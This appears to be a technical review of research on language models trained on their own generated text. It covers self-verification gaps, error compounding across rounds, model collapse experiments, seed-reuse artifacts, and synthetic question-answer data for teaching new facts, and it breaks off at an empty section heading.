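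Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's more probable answers are more often correct, using reasoning and exam questions. Picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers always beat picking one at random, but did not always beat greedy decoding. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, because short answers have higher probability and leave out useful reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the selected answers raised its accuracy over greedy decoding by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 2% on easier school problems. Both figures come from the best point reached during training, so they overstate the benefit.

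*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a model failing to identify its own good answers. A small model was trained to compute the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are numbers that describe how it stretches space. With greedy decoding, its answer was within 1% of the truth in 20% of cases. When it proposed 50 candidates, at least one was that close in 60% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close in only 19%.

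### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a quantity that an experimenter can measure before any training. The model answers each question many times and judges its own answers. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all the answers. With the symbols used above it equals

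a(1 − a)(φ − ψ) / [aφ + (1 − a)ψ].

The gap in accuracy between the answers that pass the filter and all the answers is zero when right and wrong answers pass equally often, however strict the filter is. A round of training improves the model's accuracy by at least this gap, minus any accuracy lost because the new model imitates the filtered data imperfectly.

The paper's result on trivia matters most for a loop meant to build up knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions typed into Google, Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. They argue that this is because judging whether a date is right takes the same stored fact as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the largest Qwen-2 model had a gap of 17 points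 on a starting accuracy of 9%. The smaller models had almost no gap, apparently because following the checking rules was too hard for them.

The result for facts probably doesn't always hold. The model in *Inside-Out* that recognised an answer it never produced had a large gap on that question. Reasoning also helps models recall stored facts, so a check that allows reasoning might draw on more of them than the quick correct-or-incorrect judgement used for the trivia figures.

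The gap closes over several rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and larger models didn't take noticeably longer. The gap also fell in the entrenched-error illustration, from 16.3 points to 1.6 and then to −0.7.

Song and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k attempts was right. This rate rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. They suspect that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. Part of the gain in the first round came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the format the test required, rather than from better judgement.

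Larger models had an advantage in a single round. With a suitable judging method, the gap, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the computation used to train the original model. That trend was observed in models from 2024, and stronger models may start with a larger gap on mathematics.

### How errors grow over rounds of self-labelling

The odds calculation assumes that the questions stay equally hard. In many loops they get harder or move to new topics, so the model has to label material slightly beyond what it has learned. Theorists have studied this for classifiers as gradual domain adaptation.

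Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, start from a classifier trained on labelled data. In each round the data shifts a little, the current classifier labels it, and a new classifier learns from those labels. They prove for linear classifiers that

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − s) × old loss + best possible loss + sampling error.

The loss counts mistakes and also correct answers that fall too close to the boundary between the classes. The number s is the furthest any data point moves in one round, divided by the margin the classifier is trained to keep around that boundary.

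The multiplier is at least 2, so the bound grows exponentially. Even with negligible shifts and unlimited data, a starting loss of 1% gives a bound of 64% after five rounds and a meaningless 128% after six. The loss itself can also grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which it doubles about every two rounds until it reaches 50%. However, if the classes are cleanly separable and the first classifier makes no errors, unlimited data keeps the error at zero indefinitely.

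Results on real data can be far better. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify gender in American school portraits taken before 1935. It was right 75% of the time on photographs from around 1970. Retraining it on its own labels for those later photographs raised accuracy to 77%, while repeating the process forward through the decades raised it to 84%.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) later proved a much tighter bound in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*. Under milder assumptions about the shift, the final error is at most the initial error plus terms that grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their proof limits how much the error can change when a new classifier learns from the old one's labels, so each round adds a limited amount to the error instead of multiplying it. If each round added half a percentage point, an initial error of 1% would reach 6% after ten rounds.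 Neither bound covers a language model that writes its own questions, but both are lower when the steps are small and the starting model is good.

Relabelling can also reduce error for a while, even without a filter. In a regression model with more adjustable weights than examples, Wu and colleagues found that each round removes some of the noise left over from the first fit and some of the true signal. If the noise fades faster than the signal, the error falls and then rises.

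One case of their formula has twice as many weights as examples, signal and noise of equal size, and a signal that lies in a direction where the inputs vary 25 times as much as elsewhere. In this case, the inherited noise halves every round, while the signal shrinks by about 4%. The error drops from 1.07 to 0.62 after two rounds but is above its starting value by the fifth. With unlimited rounds, the model forgets everything it learned from the original data. It loses weak signals first, much as a model that refits itself to its own samples loses rare facts first.

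A model can combine its answers to easier problems into labels for problems too hard for it to answer directly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models on tasks such as finding a route through a chain of rooms. The model solves each room, a program joins the partial routes, and the model then trains to give the whole route at once. These labels are more accurate than the model's direct answers whenever the errors from solving the parts and joining them add up to less than the error of answering directly.

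Errors in the parts of a problem still compound. If the errors were independent, a model with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms would get a 13-room route right 92% of the time, and a model with 79.9% accuracy would get it right 5% of the time. In the experiment, models with those two starting accuracies averaged 81% and 19% on larger mazes after twelve rounds.

Filtering out the faulty combinations solved only part of the problem, because a model can still fail on the cases that the filter removes. In one task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, using answers for the two halves. The combined label was wrong when a run crossed the join. Removing those labels left no correct examples of such runs, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run within a half. In long addition, the model learned to carry digits across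 the join despite a similar filter, perhaps because the training data still showed carrying at other positions.

### Imperfect checks from outside

The program that joins the partial routes is already a contribution from outside the model. An external check supplies more, and theory gives a fairly precise account of how good it has to be. Feng and colleagues study a task with two possible labels, a generator that is wrong with probability p, and a checker with the pass rates φ and ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the surviving labels becomes perfect if

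p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything wrong if p is above that value. The condition just says that right labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. With pass rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the checker can cope with a generator that is wrong up to 75% of the time.

The jump from 0% to 100% is specific to this idealised setting, where the model can place the boundary correctly if just over half the labels are right. A language model that memorises individual answers would keep the wrong ones that passed the check. Feng and colleagues found that the change was gradual when data was limited, and that with a weak checker, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more.

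The pass rates also depend on which model's mistakes the checker is judging. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, training on the ones that the stronger Llama-3 selected worked no better than training on a random selection, but training on the ones Llama-2 selected itself produced a model that beat the original. This loop also used outside information, from news articles that Llama-2 had not trained on.

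Over many rounds, the checker's own bias sets the limit. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a regression model whose checker has a fixed opinion θ<sub>c</sub> about the true weights and accepts any example close enough to what that opinion predicts. After k rounds the model's weights θ<sub>k</sub> satisfy

E‖θ<sub>k</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² ≤ c<sup>2k</sup> E‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² + sampling noise,

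with c below 1. If the batches keep growing, the noise fades and the model ends up at the checker's opinion, wherever the truth lies. A stricter checker gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

An example with a single weight shows why early gains can mislead. The true value is 0, the value the checker rates highest is 1, and the model starts at −3. Each round removes a fifth of the model's remaining distance to 1. After six rounds the model is at −0.05, almost exactly right, but further rounds move it away from the truth, to 0.57 after round 10 and eventually toward 1. It still ends closer to the truth than it started, but a model that started at −0.5 would end farther away.

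If the same regression model checked its own samples, its current weights would replace θ<sub>c</sub> and the estimate would have no fixed point to move towards. The filter would trim the samples equally on both sides, leaving the estimate unchanged on average. A fixed checker keeps adding information, though even a perfect one needs several rounds to pass it on.

Yi and colleagues tested these predictions on a generator of handwritten digits that had trained on only 500 real images. With a checker trained on 60,000, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off over 40 rounds. It ended at 21.2 on a measure of image error, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker checkers, it levelled off earlier or got worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off when the filter compared its summaries with human-written ones.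 In both tests the checker drew on far more human data than the generator had started with, so the gains show how much a model can learn from that data through accept-or-reject decisions alone.

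## Experiments that retrain models on their own free text

In the simplest version of the loop, a model writes ordinary prose, trains on it and writes more, with no questions to answer and no check on what it writes. Nakamura and colleagues point out that most reports of collapse come from experiments of this kind, usually with small models.

### Nine rounds of Wikipedia text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), is the best-known example. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on other articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next model only on these continuations and used it to generate the next set, for nine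 rounds in all.

Across five runs, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The models became clearly worse, but one with a perplexity of about 60 still predicts Wikipedia far better than the untuned model, which had a perplexity of 115. Every round started from the same model, the one that had done best on the original articles. The decline might have been steeper if each round had started from a different model.

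The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the ninth-round model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. As rare content disappeared, later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also introduced errors that the first model would almost never have produced.

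Part of this probably comes from how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. This favours typical text, as a low temperature does, so rare content would fade even with unlimited samples. Beam search also tends to repeat phrases. When the researchers penalised repetition, the models did even worse, with perplexity about double the original.

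In a second version, each round's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. This fits the theoretical result that a small share of real data removes most of the inherited error. But the models in the second version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real text may not be the only reason performance held up.

### Keeping the earlier text

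Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers normally keep their old data. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each round trained a new model from random weights, so it could learn only from its training text. The table gives the average −log p per token on held-out stories for the smallest model size, counting the model trained on the original stories as the first.

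| Training data | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replace, with growing batches | 1.82 | 2.18 | not run |
| Accumulate | 1.82 | 1.74 | not run |
| Replace, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Accumulate, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not run |

The first three rows are in the order that the regression theory predicts. The larger models followed the same pattern, and the amount of training the first model received made no important difference. Temperature had a much bigger effect. Replacing data at temperature 0.3 gave the tenth model a perplexity of about 19,000, compared with 18 at temperature 1. Accumulating data instead almost entirely removed the effect.

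In theory, accumulating data should only limit the damage, but the loss fell. The likely reason is that the models made just one pass over their data and were still undertrained, so a bigger pool gave them more training. When the models were trained on a fifth of the stories, adding three generated batches to the original one lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while going over the original stories three times lowered it to 1.99. Repeating the original stories therefore helped more than adding generated ones.

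Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, extended the comparison to fine-tuning a pre-trained model. They also added a third policy, in which all the data accumulates but each round trains on a fixed-size subset of it. This addresses the objection that accumulation does better only because it involves longer training.

Among the published Gemma 2 models (a family from Google), loss rose much more when new data replaced the old than when data accumulated. According to the model cards, which are short descriptions of each model, the first model with 2 billion parameters (*collapse_gemma-2-2b_hs2_replace_iter1_sftsd0*) had a loss of 1.06 on an evaluation set. With replacement, the loss rose to 1.89 for the third model and 2.61 for the tenth. With accumulation, it was only 1.09 for the fifth model.

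With fixed-size subsets, the seventeenth model had a loss of only 1.21. It had trained on 5 million tokens, while the fifth model under full accumulation had trained on 26 million tokens. By the seventeenth model, a uniform sample from the pool would have contained only about 6% original text.

The pattern was the same at 9 billion parameters. The first model's loss was 0.93. By the sixth model, it was 1.57 with replacement and 0.96 with accumulation. The runs used different random seeds, so a difference of a few hundredths means little, but the gap between the policies is far larger.

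All of these accumulated pools began with the original text. They don't show what happens when a developer keeps only what the model wrote.

### A billion tokens a round

Small models might collapse simply because they write poor text. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote one billion tokens and then continued training on them. Each round started from the previous round's weights but used only newly generated text. Because OLMo-2's training data is public, the researchers could also measure perplexity on the models' original training text.

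The table shows the results when the models wrote without any prompt. The average covers six standard tests, including Natural Questions, where the model has to supply a fact without being shown possible answers.

| Round | 7B average | 7B Natural Questions | 7B perplexity | 13B average | 13B Natural Questions | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9 | 29.0 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 34.5 | 9.61 |
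| 1 | 59.5 | 28.3 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 33.7 | 9.32 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 26.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 32.9 | 9.96 |
| 3 | 58.6 | 26.0 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 33.0 | 10.24 |

The decline was small but steady, and uneven across the tests. The 7B model lost a tenth of its score on Natural Questions but only 0.4 points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The ability to recall a fact unaided may decline sooner than the ability to recognise it among options, although two tests are too few to establish that.

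Changes of a few tenths are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs. The 13B model's perplexity fell from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round, but in a second evaluation of the same step it rose from 10.50 to 10.60.

Starting each text with words from the original training data helped little. With a 64-token prompt, the 7B average after three rounds was 59.0, compared with 58.6 without a prompt, and the 13B average was 63.6 either way. Three-token prompts gave slightly worse results than no prompt.

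Filtering the text by perplexity didn't produce a gain either. For one round, the 7B model wrote three times as much text as it needed, and the experimenters trained separate copies on the thirds with the lowest, middle and highest perplexity. Their average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, and the best only equalled the original model's.

Low diversity in the text doesn't explain the decline. For the 13B model, diversity rose in the first unprompted round, while the test average fell by 0.8 points. For the 7B model, the 64-token prompts led to the least diverse text by round 3 but the best test scores.

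The quality of the generated text is a more plausible cause. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared unprompted text from the 7B model with passages from the original training data. It chose the 7B model's text as better 11% of the time in round 1 and 1% in round 3. The writing therefore got worse much faster than the test scores did.

### Did the text cause the decline?

Any further training can disturb a model, so the experimenters also trained the original checkpoints on one billion tokens of existing text with the same settings. The most useful comparison is with Dolmino, the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for the next stage of its training. Training on Dolmino raised the 7B model's scores on all six tests and its average from 59.9 to 60.6, so the settings could improve that model.

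The results for the 13B model are less clear. After training on Dolmino, its average was 65.3. Its MMLU score fell from 63.4 to 59.1, but it improved on most other tests. One round of training on self-written text gave a lower average, 64.5, but Dolmino did not improve the average either.

A second control used OLMo-mix, the text from the first stage of training. With it, the 13B model averaged 65.1. The 7B model's average is listed as 66.3, which looks like an error. If it were correct, a little more of the same kind of text would have raised the score on a reading test by 19 points and lifted the 7B model above the 13B one. The 7B row also has the same perplexity as the Dolmino row to three decimal places.

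Both controls ran for a single round, so some of the decline in rounds 2 and 3 could come from restarting training several times, regardless of the text. Dolmino was also new to the model, so its advantage may come from new content as well as better writing.

### Does improvement have to come from human design?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is inherent in naive self-training. They also infer that reported self-improvement probably comes from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". The experiment supports the first claim for loops like this one, at least over three rounds. It doesn't test the second, because none of its runs used such a pipeline.

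There was little reason to expect these experiments to improve the model, because nothing in the loop favoured right answers over wrong ones. Even the perplexity filter selects text only by how typical it is for the model. Its failure is weak evidence against majority voting, and even weaker evidence against checks such as whether a program compiles.

"External intelligence" could also mean two things. One is information about particular questions, such as a document or an answer key provides. The other is a rule such as "keep the most common answer", which people invented but which contains no facts about any question. Sick and colleagues built a loop that relied on rules of this second kind, and its model still improved. The evidence fits a weaker version of the inference, that some procedure has to push the training data in a useful direction.

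A thousand questions on one subject can also train a model on the same fact, or the same mistake, many times, whereas a particular fact may hardly appear in a billion tokens of undirected prose. We therefore can't use OLMo-2's slow drift to estimate how quickly a model retrained on its own questions and answers about one subject would learn that subject or entrench an error.

### Fluent text with wrong answers

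Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested factual answers more directly. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already tuned to follow instructions, on short blocks of Wikipedia text. In separate runs, the model's own continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of each round's training data. After each round, they gave the model questions from five MMLU subjects in history, geography, religion and general facts. Each question had four answer options, so guessing would get about a quarter right.

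The researchers describe three stages. At first the model answers about as well as before. Then accuracy falls while the answers remain fluent, correctly formatted and confident. Finally the text itself breaks down. The model soon reached the last stage when all its training data was self-written, but stayed in the first for much longer when only 25% was.

One history question asked what Spain wanted in the Americas. In the 25% run, the original model correctly chose territorial expansion with a probability of 0.999. By round 6, the retrained model chose escape from oppression at home with a probability of 0.94, and it still gave that answer in round 12. In the run with only self-written data, the model was producing nonsense by round 4.

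An answer could improve and then deteriorate within the same run. The original model answered a question about ancient India incorrectly. In the 25% run, the model answered it correctly in round 1, was nearly certain of the correct answer by round 4, and had returned to the original wrong answer by round 11.

These results are good evidence that a model can stay fluent after its accuracy drops, but weaker evidence that it lost facts. The question about Spain came with a historical passage, so a wrong answer could be a failure of reading. In the history test with 50% self-written data, accuracy collapsed by round 6 with worked examples in the prompt, but stayed above chance until about round 8 with a short-answer prompt. If the same weights produce better answers in one format than another, part of the loss is in the model's ability to use its knowledge or follow instructions.

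The experiment also has no run with 0% self-written text. Training an instruction-following model on raw Wikipedia blocks could damage its answers even if people had written every block. The faster decline at higher shares of generated text suggests that this text did extra harm, but the whole decline can't be attributed to it.

Keisha and colleagues report that training on text about world religions slowed the loss of accuracy on that subject from 0.84 to 0.05 percentage points a round. However, they chose this text for its similarity to the test questions, and the mix still included real passages. The method therefore seems closer to regular review of the tested subject than to a general way of preventing the loss.

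Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It reports average accuracies of 41% to 72% for the three question formats, but its chart stays below about 35%, so the order of events is more reliable than the exact rates.

### When the random numbers repeat

Some of the fastest collapses may result simply from reusing a random seed. A computer generates random numbers by formula, and the seed is the starting value that determines the whole sequence. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that reusing one seed can fill a model's output with repeated phrases within three rounds.

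The problem arises in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random positive number q for every token in the vocabulary and picks the one with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. For any single text, this picks each token with the correct probability. But if a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in the batch uses the same values of q at a given step.

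A token whose draw is x then wins, in texts where its probability is p, with probability

exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

A token with a probability of 10% and a lucky draw of 0.05 will appear at that step in about 64% of texts generated with that draw. If training on those texts raises its probability to 30% and the next round uses the same draw, it will appear in 89%, and the next model will learn it even more strongly.

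Liu and Han tested this on base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each round, the model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on 2,100 of the continuations. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the table shows the share of four-word sequences that were distinct in a sample of its output after three rounds. This share began at 0.98 or above in all the runs.

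| | Same seeds in every round | New seeds in every round |
|---|---|---|
| One seed shared by the whole batch | 0.152 | 0.955 |
| A separate seed for each text | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The rapid loss of distinct texts required both seed sharing and repetition. Across seven models, this combination left only 4.5% to 38% of sequences distinct, while separate seeds kept at least 98% distinct. After three such rounds, the damage was also in the weights. When Liu and Han then gave each text its own seed, 46% of StableLM-2-1.6B's texts still began with its most common phrase.

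Self-training still did harm when the seeds were separate. Five of the eight models drifted slowly. Over three rounds, the perplexity of their output, as measured by GPT-2-large, rose by at least a third and at most about doubled. The other three became incoherent. By round 3, 93% of the texts from Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, contained long runs of symbols. Its diversity score was still close to 1 because the nonsense was different every time.

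Liu and Han also compared carrying weights over between rounds with restarting from the original weights each round for StableLM-2-1.6B. The perplexity of its output rose from 93 to 132 in three rounds with both methods, and was 133 after five rounds with carried weights. This is one run of one model, but it shows that the slow drift can happen without damage building up in the weights.

The fault probably affected the Gemma 2 experiments by Kazdan and colleagues. Their script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one seeded setting. When Liu and Han ran the same kind of call, every text came back 64 times. In one released batch from the 27-billion-parameter model, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times. Such a batch has far fewer independent samples than rows, and in theory a smaller sample leads to faster loss.

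Liu and Han didn't measure how much this changed the published results. If the replace and accumulate runs used the same script, comparing them is still informative, but the replace runs probably exaggerate the speed of collapse. The seed can't explain the decline that Shumailov and colleagues saw, because they generated text with beam search, which doesn't use random draws.

### How fast do the models decline?

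The experiments that measured loss on a fixed text can be compared by the average rise in −log p per token for each round of self-training. A rise of 0.1 multiplies perplexity by about 1.11. In all the runs below, each round's training data replaced the earlier data.

| Experiment | Starting weights each round | Rounds of self-training | Average rise per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, OPT-125m | the same fine-tuned model | 9 | 0.05–0.07 |
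| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 9M parameters, temperature 1 | random | 9 | 0.12 |
| The same model at temperature 0.3 | random | 9 | 0.89 |
| Kazdan and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | original model | 9 | 0.17 |
| Kazdan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | original model | 5 | 0.13 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, OLMo-2 7B, no prompt | previous round's model | 3 | 0.02 |
| Nakamura and colleagues, OLMo-2 13B, no prompt | previous round's model | 3 | 0.02 |

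The models use different tokenizers and were tested on different texts, so only the large gaps are meaningful. The gap between OLMo-2 and the small models trained from scratch is, if anything, understated, because OLMo-2 ran for only three rounds, while the 9-million-parameter model lost about 0.19 per round over its first three rounds and 0.09 per round over the next six.

The two OLMo-2 runs carried their weights forward and declined the slowest, so carrying weights forward doesn't guarantee a rapid decline. Model size alone doesn't explain the order either, because the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model declined faster than OPT-125m. The cleanest comparison comes from within a single experiment, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 made the decline about seven times as fast.

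The remaining differences are hard to explain because the experimenters changed the model, the learning rate, the amount of text and the sampling method all at once. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues make the same criticism of the whole field in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, and are developing a shared test framework, collapsebench, to make such runs comparable.

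## Experiments that teach a model new facts through questions and answers it writes itself

A model that trains on questions and answers it wrote from a document can learn new facts, unlike the models in most of the free-text experiments. Most of the experiments below run for only one or two rounds, so they are better evidence of how much of a document the model stores in its weights than of what happens after many rounds.

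### Why one reading teaches little

Suppose a document states that the Halden Bridge opened in 1931. Training on that sentence makes "1931" more probable after "the Halden Bridge opened in". It helps much less with the question "Which bridge opened in 1931?", where the model must produce the name after the date. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, but a fact in a small private collection may appear only once.

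Repeating the same text doesn't make up for this. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 265 articles and short books. Afterward it answered fewer questions about them correctly than before, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes through the text. They suspect that so much narrow text also damaged the model's general command of English.

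Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, trained a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the same collection. Training on up to 840 million tokens of the original text, repeated hundreds of times, raised the model's score by at most 3.5 points. Training on the same amount of its own rephrasings raised the score by 16.6 points.

Rephrasing a fact puts it after different words, so the model learns to recall it from more prompts. A question-answer pair trains the model directly on the kind of prompt a user would give.

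### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues also found that plain paraphrases soon bring diminishing returns, and they built a method called EntiGraph to get more variety. A language model first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, enough for many different prompts.

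The 265 source texts held 1.3 million tokens, from which EntiGraph generated 455 million, about 350 for every original token. Llama 3 8B was then trained on two passes through the generated text, with some ordinary text mixed in to limit forgetting. The main test was closed-book and used 4,609 four-option questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark built on the source texts.

| Model and condition | Accuracy |
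|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, closed-book | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training, closed-book | 56.2% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training, with retrieval | 62.6% |

In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Training on the generated text achieved 80% of the gain that retrieval gave the untrained model, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

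GPT-4 wrote this corpus, so the main result is not self-training. The student may have gained from GPT-4's better understanding of the texts as well as from the corpus's variety. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, reports a control in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the student, wrote 334 million tokens in place of GPT-4. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text at every corpus size, but it improved with size at the same rate and showed no sign of levelling off. At the largest size, the student still beat GPT-4's closed-book score. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on a stronger teacher.

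Yang also had co-authors check 150 sentences from the GPT-4 corpus. About half were subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The source text supported 94% of the rest (95% confidence interval 89% to 99%), so perhaps one sentence in forty made a factual claim that the source didn't support. The audit didn't cover the text written by the weaker generator.

### The scaling curve and its ceiling

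Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the EntiGraph corpus doubled. Yang and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which the source states some relations between pairs of names, and the student memorises exactly what it reads. The generator picks a random pair, A and C. If the source links A to B and B to C, the generator writes out the chain, and the student learns the link from A to C. After t such texts, the student's accuracy is approximately

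p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a<sub>k</sub>)<sup>t</sup>],

where p is the share of relations that the source states outright and C is the share that a reader could deduce by following chains. The sum runs over groups of deducible relations: μ(k) is the size of group k, and a<sub>k</sub> is the chance that one text reveals a given relation in it. Relations that lie on many chains turn up early and the others take far longer. Accuracy therefore grows quickly, then by a similar amount per doubling, and finally flattens near p + C.

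The formula fits the measured curve closely, but it is flexible enough that a good fit only modestly supports the theory behind it.

The ceiling, C, depends on the average number of direct links per name in the source. If that average is λ and there are very many names, then C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)). About 63% of all pairs are deducible with two links per name, and 88% with three.

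More rounds don't raise this limit. If the student becomes the next generator and follows chains of the links it has just learned, those chains connect only what the source already connected, because each learned link already stands for a chain in the source. A real generator can go beyond the toy one by using background knowledge, but it can also make wrong deductions, which the toy generator never does.

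### Questions and answers against rewritten documents

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared training on generated question-answer pairs with training on three kinds of rewritten document, all based on the same QuALITY texts. In the version closest to self-training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on data it had written itself. It learned more from question-answer pairs than from the same number of tokens of any kind of document. The answers needed a short explanation, because training on answers without one gave poor accuracy. The gains were levelling off by 350 million tokens, with accuracy still below that of retrieval.

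Training on questions and answers helped even when they covered unrelated material. Han and colleagues mixed rewritten QuALITY documents with questions about medical records, and the model learned more about QuALITY than it did from the documents alone. Practice at answering questions apparently taught it to recall what it had stored. Questions about the QuALITY texts helped even more, so the question-answer pairs also supplied facts. Even when the facts are new to the model, a higher closed-book score after this kind of training therefore reflects both added knowledge and easier recall.

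Mixing both forms equally, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the generator, worked better than either form alone. The mixture reached 67.0% at 700 million tokens, a relative 2.6% better than retrieval, and was still improving. The best recipe also told the generator to focus each rewritten document on a particular question, and it beat retrieval by 4.4%. Smaller students needed much more text to match retrieval. A 14-billion-parameter model needed about 100 times as many tokens as the source contained, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed about 800 times as many.

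*Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) distills knowledge from a teacher to a student that are copies of the same model. Only the teacher has the document in its prompt. The only other difference is a small set of added weights (LoRA) that store what the student learns.

### SEAL: rewarding the model for useful training data

In these methods a person decides what the generator should write. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, instead trained the generator to write whatever helps it learn. Their system, SEAL, used the base model Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a collection of short Wikipedia passages with questions that people wrote about them. One round went as follows:

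1. The model reads each of 50 passages and writes five separate lists of its implications.
2. For each list, a copy of the model trains on the text with LoRA. The experimenters repeat this with three random seeds.
3. Each copy answers the SQuAD questions about that passage without seeing the passage.
4. The list whose copies scored best, out of the five, becomes a training example of good writing.
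5. The generator trains on the 50 winning lists.

That takes 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. After two rounds, the experimenters tested the generator on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They updated the model either on one passage at a time or on all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage at a time | All 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
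| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The rise from 33.5% to 47.0% is large. In the single-passage test, the lead over GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model, is about seven questions, too few to count as a real difference. The lead is wider with 200 passages, but in that test GPT-4.1's text also did worse than the text the small model wrote before training.

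Much of the improvement was also available without any reward. Zweiger and colleagues tried other instructions to the generator, again one passage at a time:

| What the model writes | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| A long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
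| Several rewrites of the passage | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Asking for a long list or for rewrites beat the main reported result. The reward improved results with every instruction, but the second round brought large gains only for the two formats that had started lowest. Question-answer pairs ranked last at the start, which seems to contradict the finding by Han and colleagues. But the two experiments differ in several ways, including that Han and colleagues asked for explanations in the answers and generated far more text per document.

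SEAL's reward comes from outside the model. People wrote the SQuAD questions and reference answers that the loop needs to choose the winning list. The test passages were new, so the questions didn't reveal the facts being tested. Instead, the generator learned from them which kind of writing produces a model that can answer such questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is in its context. That would remove the need for human questions, but the model would then reward text that agrees with its own reading of the passage, including its misreadings.

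The two rounds also make the model better at writing lists without adding to the facts it knows, because the experimenters use the copies that learned the passages only to score the lists. When they instead applied updates one after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages declined.

### Does a better generator write better data?

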